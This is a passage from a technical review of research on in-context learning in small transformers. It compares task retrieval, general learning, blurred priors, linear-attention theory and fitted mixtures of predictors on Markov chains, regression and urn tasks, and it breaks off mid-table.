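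An average works well for comparing chains. The log probability a chain gives to a sequence is a sum of one term per transition, plus a term for the first state, so averaging suitable codes for the pairs can collect the evidence for each chain. The average over many pairs from the same chain also varies little from one position to the next, even though the individual pairs change.

The network needs the first MLP, between its two attention blocks, because attention can only add a code for the earlier state to a code for the later one. The average of these sums depends only on how often each state occurs, so it would be the same for the sticky and alternating chains. The MLP makes the code for each pair nonlinear, which preserves the information about pairs when the codes are averaged.

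The 1-Mem circuit is a simpler version of the same design. The first attention block averages the states themselves, and the two MLPs use this average and the current state to retrieve a stored table. In the 1-Gen circuit, the first MLP turns the same kind of average directly into a forecast, and the current state has almost no influence.

### The induction head

The networks that used 2-Gen had a different circuit, called an induction head. Researchers had earlier found induction heads in language models, where they look for a previous occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found a version that computes probabilities (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, 2024). They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain, so the transformers had no fixed set of chains to retrieve from.

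The first attention layer again copies the previous state and stores it next to the state at the current position. The second layer compares the latest state with these copies and attends to the positions where they match. Those positions hold the states that came right after earlier occurrences of the latest state, and their average gives the forecast. In the sequence C A B C A D C A, for example, the latest state is A. The states that followed A earlier are B and D, so the circuit gives each a probability of one half. The ideal 2-Gen predictor would smooth these proportions by adding one to each count.

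Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers without MLPs can do this. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the first MLP encoded the pairs before the second layer compared them, but the steps were otherwise the same.

Induction heads tend to form suddenly. The networks of Edelman and colleagues first gave every state the same probability, then used the frequencies of single states, and then quickly switched to those of pairs. The two layers depend on each other, because the second layer's search for matches needs the stored copies, which are of little use without that search. The solution based on single-state frequencies may also delay the switch to pairs. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where these frequencies didn't help, the networks learned to use pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

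The task recognition head and the induction head both begin by forming pairs, but they differ in the second attention layer. The recognition head averages all the pairs to identify a chain whose probabilities are already in the weights. The induction head uses only the pairs that begin with the current state, about a tenth of them when there are ten states, and gets the probabilities from the context.

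This difference explains much of why, with 128 chains, 2-Mem needs only about 100 states and 2-Gen needs about 10,000. When the transition probabilities come from a uniform distribution, each transition typically multiplies the odds of the true chain over another random chain by about 2.5, so a few dozen transitions are usually enough to identify the true chain among 128. The general predictor has to estimate 90 separate probabilities, so its loss is still about 0.045 nats above the minimum after 1,000 states and 0.0045 after 10,000.

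1-Mem needs a sequence of about 1,000 states, because random chains tend to visit each state with similar frequency. Edelman and colleagues note that these frequencies become uniform as the number of possible states goes to infinity. At 256 states, the length of the training sequences, 2-Mem still performs much better than 2-Gen, so training strongly favors retrieval in a network that can store all its chains.

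### Swapping one chain for another

If the second MLP gets the chain's identity from the task vector, replacing that vector with one from another chain should make the network predict with the other chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequences from one chain, saved the output of the second attention block at each position, and inserted it while the network processed sequences from another chain. The network's predictions then matched those of a predictor that infers the chain from the first sequence but takes the current state from the second.

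In the two-chain example, this would be like inserting a *φ* of −0.8 while the network reads A A A A B. The current state is still B, but the predicted probability of another B falls from about 0.9 to about 0.1. The experiment shows that the network uses the vector to choose a chain. Replacing the output of the first attention block worked similarly for 1-Mem.

The vectors from different chains also overlapped early in training but later formed a separate cluster for each chain. Identifying one of *K* equally likely chains takes log₂ *K* bits of information, which is 5 bits for 32 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated that the information in the task vector rose toward this limit during training. This estimate is weaker evidence than the swap because it assumes that the vector is exactly an average of encoded pairs and that its random variation is normally distributed. With 64 chains, the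 estimate fell late in training, which the researchers think is probably an artifact of their method.

A task vector could distinguish the chains either by encoding the posterior over the seen chains or by summarizing the transitions, with the second MLP computing the rest. The second possibility would be closer to general learning, since a summary of transitions is as informative about a held-out chain as about a seen one.

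To find out which it was, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from the vector. For comparison, they built one set of vectors to identify chains and another to record transitions, and tested how well the other kind of information could be decoded from each set. The decoders recovered the chain's identity better from the network's vectors than from those built to record transitions, provided there were not too many chains for the size of the network. They never recovered the transition frequencies better from the network's vectors than from those built to identify chains. This favours the posterior, although with larger numbers of chains the test showed no clear preference for either kind of information.

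Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for dice, regression and Markov chains, with three seen tasks each. The mixture of task vectors in a network tracked the posterior, and changing the mixture changed the predictions accordingly.

The mechanism is less clear at higher task counts, which are more relevant to intermediate task diversity. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the traced circuit alone no longer reproduced the predictions well, and restoring single connections helped only a little. But swapping the task vector still had the expected effect. These networks therefore seem to retrieve solutions in much the same way, but with interactions between blocks that the three-step description leaves out.

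### Success on held-out tasks

The main objection to this view is that networks trained on enough tasks can solve tasks for which they have no stored solution. Raventós and colleagues conclude from their regression experiments that Bayesian inference over the training tasks "cannot fully" account for in-context learning. On an unseen task, more context only makes a retrieval predictor assign more probability to the wrong seen task, as with the 0.6 coin.

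Kirsch and colleagues trained networks that can do more than retrieve stored solutions. After training only on scrambled digits, a network given 99 examples of scrambled clothing in its context classified the next one correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also reached 100 percent on sets of ten random inputs with random labels. Nothing the network had stored about digits could supply those labels, so it must have taken them from the context.

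One reply is that retrieval describes only networks below the transition to general learning. This is fairly convincing for Markov chains, where the networks that generalize have an induction head and those that retrieve have a task recognition head. But a recognition head does not by itself prevent a network from generalizing. In the two-chain example, *φ* settles near 0.2 for a held-out chain that stays in its current state 60 percent of the time, and a different second MLP could convert that into the correct probability of 0.6. Gibson and colleagues confirmed that a recognition head can generalize in this way if it has a wide enough task vector and trains on enough chains.

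The reply is weaker for regression. The networks of Raventós and colleagues stopped matching the retrieval predictor closely at about 64 tasks, far below the threshold of at least 16,384. In between, they did worse than the retrieval predictor on seen tasks and better on held-out ones. Imperfect storage might explain why they did worse on seen tasks, but exact retrieval can't explain why they did better on held-out ones. A defender of the retrieval view can point out that over much of this range, more data brought the predictions closer to retrieval on seen tasks, so the networks may not have finished learning to retrieve. But that wouldn't explain how they solve held-out tasks in the meantime.

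## The view that networks fill in the space between seen tasks

Exact retrieval can't explain networks that solve held-out tasks at intermediate task counts. A network could instead use the seen tasks to estimate where tasks tend to lie. It would then do well on new tasks that are close to the seen ones, fall in the same region or point in the same directions. Such a network does more than retrieve, but it hasn't learned a general algorithm, because its success still depends on which tasks were in the training set.

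### Blurring the stored tasks

The simplest way to loosen retrieval in regression is to replace each seen task with a Gaussian cloud. The prior of the retrieval predictor puts all its probability on the *M* seen vectors *w*₁ to *w*_M. The blurred prior spreads each vector's share around it, with a standard deviation, or width, of τ in every direction:

*p*(*w*) = (1/*M*) Σᵢ N(*w*; *w*ᵢ, τ²I)

Raventós and colleagues derive the best predictor for this prior. As before, X holds the example inputs, *y* their targets and σ² the noise variance. Bayes' rule multiplies each cloud by the probability of the targets, which gives a product of two exponentials:

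exp(−‖*y* − X*w*‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖*w* − *w*ᵢ‖²/2τ²)

Both exponents are quadratic in *w*, so the product is another Gaussian in *w* times a factor that does not depend on *w*. The posterior therefore also consists of *M* clouds. Let *r*ᵢ = *y* − X*w*ᵢ be the part of the targets that seen task *i* leaves unexplained. Completing the square gives each cloud a new centre,

*m*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹ Xᵀ*r*ᵢ

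and the leftover factor gives it a new weight,

βᵢ ∝ exp(−½ *r*ᵢᵀ(σ²I + τ²XXᵀ)⁻¹ *r*ᵢ)

The predictor estimates the hidden vector as the weighted average Σᵢ βᵢ*m*ᵢ. The examples increase the weight of clouds whose tasks leave small residuals, and they shift each cloud's centre by a ridge regression on its task's residuals.

The width controls how far the centres can move. At zero width the penalty σ²/τ² is infinite, so the centres stay where they are and the formula reduces to the retrieval predictor. When the clouds are very wide, the penalty almost vanishes and, given enough examples, every centre moves close to the least-squares solution, wherever it started. Ordinary ridge regression corresponds to a single cloud of width 1 around zero.

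The pool with slopes −1 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 shows both effects. Suppose a held-out task has slope 1 and every example has *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The table gives the estimated slope.

| Examples | Width 0 (retrieval) | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 99 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

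With a width of 0.1, a single example puts 99.7 percent of the weight on the cloud around 2 but barely moves that cloud's centre. Moving the centre halfway to the true slope takes 25 examples, compared with one example when the width is 0.5.

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyze a more general version of this prior. Each cloud stands for a group of related tasks, and each group has its own typical inputs, so the inputs help to identify the group. They show that, under mild assumptions, reweighting dominates when there are few examples in the context and shifting dominates when there are many. They identify reweighting with task retrieval and shifting with learning a new task. On this account, one optimal predictor produces both modes.

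The same analysis explains how more examples can temporarily make predictions worse. In the column for width 0.1, the error is 0.50 without examples, 0.95 after one and 0.20 after 99. The first example puts the weight on the wrong cloud, and it then takes many more to move the centre away. Lin and Lee suggest that this explains a similar rise and fall in the errors of language models. They also predicted that examples with wrong labels would help a model only while there were few of them, since the model would eventually learn the wrong task from a long list. They then observed this in Llama 2, GPT-4 and other models of the time.

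In Lin and Lee's model, the clouds are part of the training data. Each group contains infinitely many slightly different tasks, so a predictor with some width is optimal. With a finite pool of tasks, zero width gives the lowest training error, so any width would have to come from the network itself, for instance because it can't store thousands of vectors precisely.

### Tests between and around the seen tasks

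Raventós and colleagues tested their regression networks on paths that lead from one seen task to another. A point on the path between seen tasks *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ has the direction of *aw*ᵢ + (1 − *a*)*w*ⱼ, where *a* runs from 0 to 1. They rescaled each point to the average length of the two endpoints. Without this rescaling, some vectors near the middle of a path would be very short. They averaged the error at each value of *a* over many pairs of tasks.

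With 2⁵ (32) seen tasks, the network's error matched the retrieval predictor's along the whole path and was much higher than ridge regression's in the middle. With 2¹⁰ (1,024) tasks, the network did better than retrieval in the middle but worse than ridge. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, just above the threshold, it did as well as ridge even in the middle. The retrieval predictor failed in the middle at all three task counts.

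The result for 1,024 tasks fits the view that networks fill in the gaps between seen tasks, but it does not show that they blend the two tasks at the ends of a path. In a random pool of that size, several other seen tasks usually lie closer to the midpoint than the endpoints do, so the midpoint is much like any other held-out task. Blurred storage is also only one of several possible causes of an error that falls between the two references.

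They also compared the network with a predictor that uses the blurred prior. At each task count, they searched by simulation for the blur width with the lowest error on held-out tasks. This favours the blurred predictor, because the network gets no information during training about its error on held-out tasks. Even so, the network had a lower error than the best blurred predictor from 2¹³ (8,192) tasks onward.

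This rules out a natural explanation for the upper part of the middle range, that the network is a retrieval predictor with an imprecise memory. A network that stored every task with the same blur in all directions could not do so well on new tasks, whatever the amount of blur. Below 8,192 tasks, imprecise storage remains possible. The test also did not cover clouds that are longer in some directions than in others, or wider where seen tasks are sparse. But the more freely the clouds can stretch and merge, the closer their sum can come to the general predictor's smooth prior, and the less the explanation differs from general learning.

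### General learning within a region

A network can also learn a procedure that works for any task in the region that training covered but not beyond it. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) was an early study of such limits in transformers trained on mixtures of function families. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that these transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and targets changed at test time, even after training on diverse tasks. Goddard and colleagues then studied a milder change, in which all tasks are linear but training covers only part of the space of linear tasks.

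Each of their tasks is a vector of ten numbers with length 1, so the tasks lie on a sphere. They took the training tasks from a cap around one point, the pole. A 90-degree cap covers half the sphere, and a 180-degree cap covers all of it. Every training sequence used a new task from the cap, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorize. They trained 12 ten-layer transformers, one for each cap size from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and tested them with 50 examples per sequence. The test tasks came from narrow bands at different distances from the pole.

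With caps of up to about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere, including on the part of the sphere left out of training. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.25 to the targets, the switch from the specialized solution to the general one came at about 135 degrees. The switch appears across networks trained separately on caps of different widths, so it doesn't show how any one network changes during training.

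The networks trained on wide caps did not learn the predictor that is optimal for their training tasks. That predictor assigns no probability to tasks outside the cap, so at best it treats such a task as the closest one inside. For a cap of 135 degrees and a test task 175 degrees from the pole, the closest task inside is 40 degrees away, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.47. The network trained on this cap had a far lower error. Even networks trained on caps of only 45 degrees had some success on tasks outside them.

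Specialization also helps when there are few examples. In that case, the networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees had lower errors inside their caps than ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. A narrow range of possible tasks makes up for missing examples, much as it does in retrieval. But with long contexts, the network trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares even inside that cap.

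The change came near 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, although a cap of that size covers 75 percent of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten. Generalization therefore does not seem to require training tasks that cover almost the whole sphere. The angle was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. In a classification version of the problem, the change came at about 135 degrees. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters. No theory yet explains these angles.

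In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues also limited the number of seen tasks. They trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 cap sizes and ten task counts between 4 and 2,048. They called an error low if it was below 1 percent of the largest possible error. The results fell into three phases.

| Training tasks | New tasks near the pole | New tasks on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
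| Too few | High error | High error |
| Enough, but from too narrow a cap | Low error | High error |
| Enough, and from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The researchers call the phase with too few tasks "in-weights learning", though it is closer to what this report calls task retrieval. On arcs between seen tasks, networks in this phase did about as well as the retrieval predictor, and networks trained on more tasks did better. Networks trained on few tasks spread over a wide cap had high errors even near the pole, which suggests that the density of the tasks matters as well as their number.

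Networks in the intermediate phase are the clearest case of learners that neither just memorize their training tasks nor generalize fully. They solve new tasks from the same cap as the training tasks, so a test limited to that cap would make them look like general learners. Only a test with tasks from outside the cap can show that they are not.

### Learners that keep only the spread of the tasks

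A learner could also keep only the tasks' average and how widely they vary in each direction, ignoring individual tasks and the edges of their region. Linear attention behaves this way. It is a simplified form of transformer attention that leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) reduces a single layer of linear attention to a form simple enough for exact calculation.

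Suppose there are ℓ examples, and each input has *d* entries with variance 1/*d*. The layer first forms a summary of the context,

*h* = (*d*/ℓ) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Averaged over the inputs, *h* equals the hidden vector *w*, but *h* is noisy when the context is short. The layer estimates *w* as Γ*h*, where Γ is a matrix that is fixed by training and is the same for all contexts. The estimate also includes a small term, a fixed vector times the average squared target.

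Linear attention is too rigid for full retrieval. In a case with one unknown, inputs of variance 1, and seen slopes of −1 and 1, the retrieval formula simplifies to tanh(*S*/σ²), where *S* is the sum of the products *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. This is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Linear attention can only multiply *S*/ℓ by a constant, which gives a straight line. When a held-out task has slope 0.5, the retrieval estimate moves to 1 as the examples accumulate. The linear attention estimate moves to about 0.5, provided that training used long contexts. Because the layer cannot select a single seen task, it fills in the space between seen tasks whether or not this reduces the training error.

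With plenty of training data and long vectors, the best choice of the matrix is approximately

Γ = R(R + *q*I)⁻¹, where R = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ

Here *k* is the task count, and *q* = (*v* + σ²)*d*/ℓ is the noise in the summary, where *v* is the average squared entry of the task vectors. The predictor depends on the seen tasks only through R, which is their covariance if their mean is zero, so two pools with the same R produce the same predictor even if they have no task in common. In a direction where the tasks have variance λ, the layer multiplies the summary by λ/(λ + *q*). It therefore keeps most of the signal in directions where the seen tasks vary a lot and removes it where they do not vary.

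When the vectors are long, the average squared target varies little between contexts, so the additional term can act as a constant offset and could therefore store the average task. Lu and colleagues and later researchers using the same model center their tasks on zero, so this part of the account has not been properly tested.

The theory predicts a change when the task count *k* reaches the number of entries *d*. With fewer tasks, there are *d* − *k* directions in which no seen task has any component, and the layer can't predict anything about them. Lu and colleagues calculate the difference between the errors on held-out and seen tasks for long contexts and ample training data. Without noise in the targets, this difference is 1 − *k*/*d* up to *k* = *d* and zero after that. The retrieval predictor needs exponentially many tasks in *d* to do well on new ones.

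Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and MLPs on vectors of 20, 40 and 80 numbers. The difference again became small when the task count was near *d* or somewhat below it. This seems to conflict with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks had vectors of only eight numbers but still followed the retrieval predictor with 64 tasks. A likely reason is that Lu and colleagues used much less training data. With vectors of 20 numbers and 20 tasks, their networks had about 200 different sequences per task, compared with about two million in Raventós and colleagues' experiment. A network with so few sequences may learn the general spread of the tasks well before it can distinguish them precisely.

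Linear attention is also simple enough that its training can be analyzed mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) merge the layer's weights so that its prediction depends linearly on them. This lets them calculate the exact weights at every moment of training, for any given set of training data.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to test tasks with a different covariance from the training tasks. It derives a measure of misalignment that is large when the test tasks vary most in directions where the training tasks vary least. A simple version is the trace of C_test C_train⁻¹, the test covariance times the inverse of the training covariance. The full measure also accounts for the limited number of tasks and examples.

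In this theory of linear attention, how hard a new task is depends on the direction in which it lies, whereas for a blurred prior it depends on the distance to the nearest seen tasks. Additional training tasks can therefore raise the error if the test tasks lie in weak directions. When only a few training tasks are available, it can be better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks use.

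Letey and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer with softmax attention on many task covariances and compared its errors with the measure. The rank correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple trace and 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity. Covariance therefore predicts well which kinds of new task will be hard for such a network, although the refinements add little to the simple version. This does not show that the network stores only a covariance. Regression networks match the retrieval predictor at low task counts, and doing so requires the exact list of tasks. A network that also used higher-order statistics of the task set would come closer to that list.

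### Tasks from a few subspaces

Linear attention can generalize to combinations of tasks that never occur in training. Suppose the tasks are vectors of three numbers, and every training task has the form (*a*, 0, 0) or (0, *b*, 0). These tasks form a cross in a plane, but their variance is the same in every direction of the plane. Linear attention can't distinguish the cross from a filled disc, so it also handles (1, 1, 0). It fails on (0, 0, 1) because the training tasks have no spread in that direction.

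Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a general version of this. Their training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other, and their test tasks come from a subspace that lies between them. In the limit of long contexts, the error of optimal linear attention falls to the noise level at every angle between the training subspaces. If the test subspace instead tilts out of the span of all training tasks by an angle θ, the layer recovers only the part of the task inside the span, and an error of *q* sin²θ remains, where *q* is now the dimension of the span.

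They found the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2-type transformer trained on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. With long contexts, its error was close to zero for test tasks anywhere between the two subspaces, but levelled off at the theoretical value outside their span. This failure did not come from a lack of information, since the contexts held up to 150 noiseless examples, more than enough to determine 20 unknowns. The network had learned a procedure that leaves out the directions its training never used. Goddard and colleagues cite a similar failure that Hill, Eyre and Creager found in 2025 when they tested transformers on task vectors at right angles to the seen ones.

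The pattern also holds for some nonlinear functions. Kwon and colleagues trained transformers on random multiples of three cosine functions, with only one of the three in each sequence. These networks had low errors on mixtures of the three. Networks trained on multiples of a single cosine did worse the further the test function was from that cosine. The results were similar for Hermite polynomials. These results suggest that the early findings of Yadlowsky and colleagues may not apply to all new combinations of functions. They do not overturn those findings, because a mixture of three fixed functions is still a linear regression problem with three unknown coefficients.

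Networks also seem to learn the directions that many tasks share before the others. In Kwon and colleagues' analysis of two overlapping subspaces, linear attention learns the shared directions first and the rest soon afterwards. The overlap can shorten the slow initial phase of training by up to about 17 percent. Goddard and colleagues observed something similar with a 45-degree cap. Early in training, the transformer used only the part of each input that points toward the cap's pole.

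Kwon and colleagues suggest that networks appear to generalize beyond the training tasks because the test tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. For softmax transformers, this condition is not enough. The tasks in a 15-degree cap span all ten dimensions, but the network trained on them failed on tasks far from the pole. The covariance of the training tasks partly explains this failure, since at least 93 percent of the squared length of every task in the cap lies along the pole and the other nine directions share the rest. But covariance does not explain the results for a finite pool of random tasks. In the experiment of Raventós and colleagues, eight random vectors span the space, and 64 vary substantially in every direction. The transformer still matched the retrieval predictor at 64 tasks, because softmax attention and MLPs let it tell individual tasks apart.

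## The view that networks average retrieval and general learning

A transformer that can tell its training tasks apart may still do fairly well on new ones if it doesn't rely on retrieval alone. On the averaging view, a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks outputs a weighted average of the retrieval predictor's output and the general predictor's, so it needs no separate strategy for this range. The weights change with the number of tasks and the length of training.

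### A mixture of four predictors

Park and colleagues developed this idea for Markov chains in 2024. They trained transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 chains. At many points during training, they searched for the weighted average of the four predictors (1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem) that came closest to the network's forecasts. If *p* is the network's forecast and *p*ₐ is the forecast of predictor *a*, the best weights *w*ₐ minimize the average over many contexts of

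(*p* − Σₐ *w*ₐ*p*ₐ)², where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

With the sticky and alternating chains, for example, 2-Gen gives another B a probability of 0.50 after the context A A A A B, and 2-Mem gives it 0.89. A network that weighted these two equally would give it about 0.70. Other mixtures of the four would give the same number, so one context can't determine the weights. The researchers therefore fitted the weights to many sequences from seen chains.

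The remaining error was about 0.001 in most conditions and rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries where one predictor takes over from another. Both errors are small, but the fit is worst where the averaging view matters most. Away from the boundaries, a single predictor already describes the network well, so almost any scheme that includes it will fit.

The weights also changed in an orderly way during training. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, and after about 1,000 steps it began to move slowly to 2-Mem. As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the fit with four irrelevant predictors, one of which always forecast the same state. The weights of these predictors stayed nearly constant during training. When the fit also included the four real predictors, the irrelevant ones received almost no weight.

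This method has a lot of freedom, because it fits a new set of weights for every network at every point in training. It describes how the mixture changes but can't predict the mixture for a new task count.

### Three kinds of task

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the separately fitted weights with a single formula. They trained small transformers in three settings, with task counts from 4 to 4,096.

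| Setting | One task | Retrieval predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | An urn with fixed proportions of 8, 12 or 16 kinds of ball | Averages the seen urns, weighted by how well they fit the balls drawn so far | Counts each kind of ball and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | A vector of 8, 12 or 16 numbers | Averages the seen vectors, weighted by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression |
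| Classification | An item with the label 0 or 1 | Compares the last item with all stored items and uses their labels | Compares the last item with the items in the context and copies their labels |

The classification setting differs from the other two because each sequence mixes many tasks. The last item is a new noisy version of one that appeared earlier, so both predictors can label it. Retrieval is more accurate on seen items because it compares the noisy item with a clean stored version, whereas the general predictor compares two noisy versions.

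In all three settings, the proposed output of the network is

output = *w* × retrieval predictor + (1 − *w*) × general predictor

Here *w* is the posterior probability of the retrieval predictor after training. In this account, each predictor uses Bayes' rule to weigh the possible tasks, and training acts like a second application of the rule that weighs the two predictors against each other.

### How training sets the weight

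The weight depends on the log odds η in favour of retrieval, with *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). When η is 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and when it is 3 retrieval has 95 percent. The formula for η is

η = γ*N*^(1−α) (*L*_G − *L*_M) − ln 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

*N* is the amount of training, *L*_G and *L*_M are the average losses of the general and retrieval predictors on seen tasks, and *K*_G and *K*_M are their complexities. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the network's outputs.

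The first term measures the evidence for retrieval. When a predictor's forecasts are probabilities, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, so a difference in loss is a difference in log probability. If the two coins seen in training land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, a particular sequence with 80 heads in 100 flips is about five times as probable under the retrieval predictor as under the general one, which adds 1.6 to the log odds of retrieval. An ideal Bayesian learner would add a similar amount for every training sequence and soon be almost certain of retrieval.

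Networks learn much less from each sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), as it often does in neural networks. Summing this over training gives an effective amount of evidence proportional to *N*^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence.

The second term favors simple predictors. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code together with any data it needs. The retrieval predictor needs the full list of seen tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The exponent β controls how strongly complexity counts against a predictor.

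Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 6, and the evidence term reaches 3 after 10,000 training steps. The log odds of retrieval are then −3, which gives it a weight of 5 percent. After 40,000 steps the evidence term is 6 and the weight is 50 percent, and after 90,000 steps the weight is 95 percent. A larger pool slows this shift both because the list of tasks is longer and because the two predictors' losses on seen tasks are closer together.

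Wider MLPs shifted the balance towards retrieval, and Wurgaft and colleagues could match this by lowering β. Park and colleagues had seen the same effect in their Markov chain networks. 2-Gen appeared with only 32 chains when the MLPs were much narrower than usual, but never appeared with 64 chains in a network with much wider MLPs. Both results fit the idea that a network with more storage capacity has a weaker bias against storing a long list of tasks.

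### The fit

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with their networks on 72 maps. Each map covers one combination of settings, such as context length and MLP width, and shows how 11 networks with different task counts develop during training. The formula has three parameters, while fitting weights separately at every point, as in the Markov chain experiments, would take more than 900 for many of these maps. The researchers fitted the three parameters to 80 percent of the points on a map and checked the result on the rest.

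| Setting | Measure of fit to the network's outputs | Mean score | Correlation of *w* with relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Some scores in the third column are stricter tests than others. An R² of 0.97 means the formula accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the outputs. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it would not reveal that a network's forecasts were consistently too cautious. All three scores also include the large areas of each map where one predictor dominates and the averaging makes little difference.

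The last column compares the predicted weight with relative distance, the score that places a network between the two references. This is stronger evidence because the researchers did not use relative distance to fit the formula. The formula therefore predicts well where networks move from one reference to the other, but only with all three parameters. Without α, for example, the predicted shift to retrieval is much too fast.

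The formula also fit some results poorly. In three classification maps with 16-dimensional items, the networks clearly behaved more like the retrieval predictor when there were few tasks, even though the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general predictor's program by five in these maps, which improved the fit, but the formula still gave retrieval too little weight at some low task counts. They regard the link between program length and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation of their analysis. In some other runs, the networks stopped moving towards retrieval early, although the formula would eventually give it all the weight.

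Cagnetta and Christensen object that this framework describes the shift without deriving it from the data. For the same urn setting, they counted how many numbers a learner has to estimate for each predictor. With 64 symbols and 1,024 topics, retrieval requires estimating 64,512 free probabilities. The general rule is a linear function of the symbol counts, up to a rescaling, so a learner can find it by estimating 64², or 4,096, numbers, however many topics there are. Their transformers approached each predictor at roughly the amount of data that these counts imply without any fitted parameters. This supports the order in which the two predictors appear and explains it more concretely than program length does, but it doesn't show that a network in transition averages them.

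### A test on held-out tasks

In the formula, *w* depends on training but not on the current context, so a network that followed the formula would give retrieval the same weight even when the context clearly fits no training task. A fully Bayesian learner would update the weight as it processed the context, multiplying the odds of the two predictors by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that context.

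In the two-coin example, if training has left both predictors with equal weight, a Bayesian learner that sees 60 heads in 100 flips would then give retrieval almost no weight. Such a sequence is about 8,500 times as probable under the general predictor as under the retrieval predictor.

| Flips so far | Forecast with equal weights | Updated weight of retrieval | Forecast with updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
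| 6 heads in 10 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

For a held-out coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the forecast with equal weights settles at about 0.70 rather than 0.60 as the context grows. The two ways of averaging give almost the same forecasts on the seen coin, so only held-out tasks can clearly distinguish them. In general, a fixed average that gives the retrieval predictor weight *w* should keep a fraction *w* of that predictor's error on a held-out task, even with a very long context. An experimenter can estimate *w* from seen tasks and check whether the error on held-out tasks levels off at that fraction of the retrieval predictor's error.

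Wurgaft and colleagues haven't run this test. They fitted and evaluated their formula only on sequences from seen tasks, and they call the extension to held-out tasks an important step. The 20 percent of points they set aside were new combinations of training time and task count, still with sequences from seen tasks. A network that gave retrieval less weight on unfamiliar contexts could have scored just as well in this evaluation.

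Park and colleagues had already done something similar. They used the weights fitted on seen chains to predict the networks' errors on held-out chains. With 64 chains, the mixture reproduced both the sudden drop in error when 2-Gen appeared and the slow rise as 2-Mem replaced it. The fitted weights also predicted the results for a different version of the network, trained on 128 chains, where the arrival of 2-Gen hardly changed the error on seen chains but greatly reduced it on held-out ones. These successful predictions support the averaging view because the fit used no held-out chains.

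These results also count against full Bayesian updating. The contexts were typically 400 states long, far longer than a Bayesian learner needs to detect that a held-out chain matches none of the stored ones. Such a learner would have kept relying on 2-Gen for held-out chains while switching to 2-Mem for seen ones, so its error on held-out chains would not have risen during the switch.

But the weights were not entirely fixed, because the networks always did slightly better on held-out chains than the mixture predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that 2-Mem may develop on top of 2-Gen, with a circuit that activates 2-Mem mainly for seen chains. They also describe a network, trained on 32 chains, in which the mixture of 2-Mem and 1-Gen changed with context length. A fixed average therefore seems to be a good approximation for Markov chains, with a small correction in the direction that Bayesian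 updating would predict. Whether the same is true for urns, regression and classification remains an open question.

### Other computations with similar outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is limited to two predictors. They chose settings in which two are largely sufficient, and they expect that extending the model to the four Markov chain predictors would be straightforward. A harder problem is a predictor that is on neither list but gives similar outputs, such as retrieval with blurred storage. The table compares its estimates with those of the average for a held-out task with slope 1, using the earlier pool with slopes −1 and 2.

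| Examples | Equal average of retrieval and ridge | Retrieval with a blur of width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
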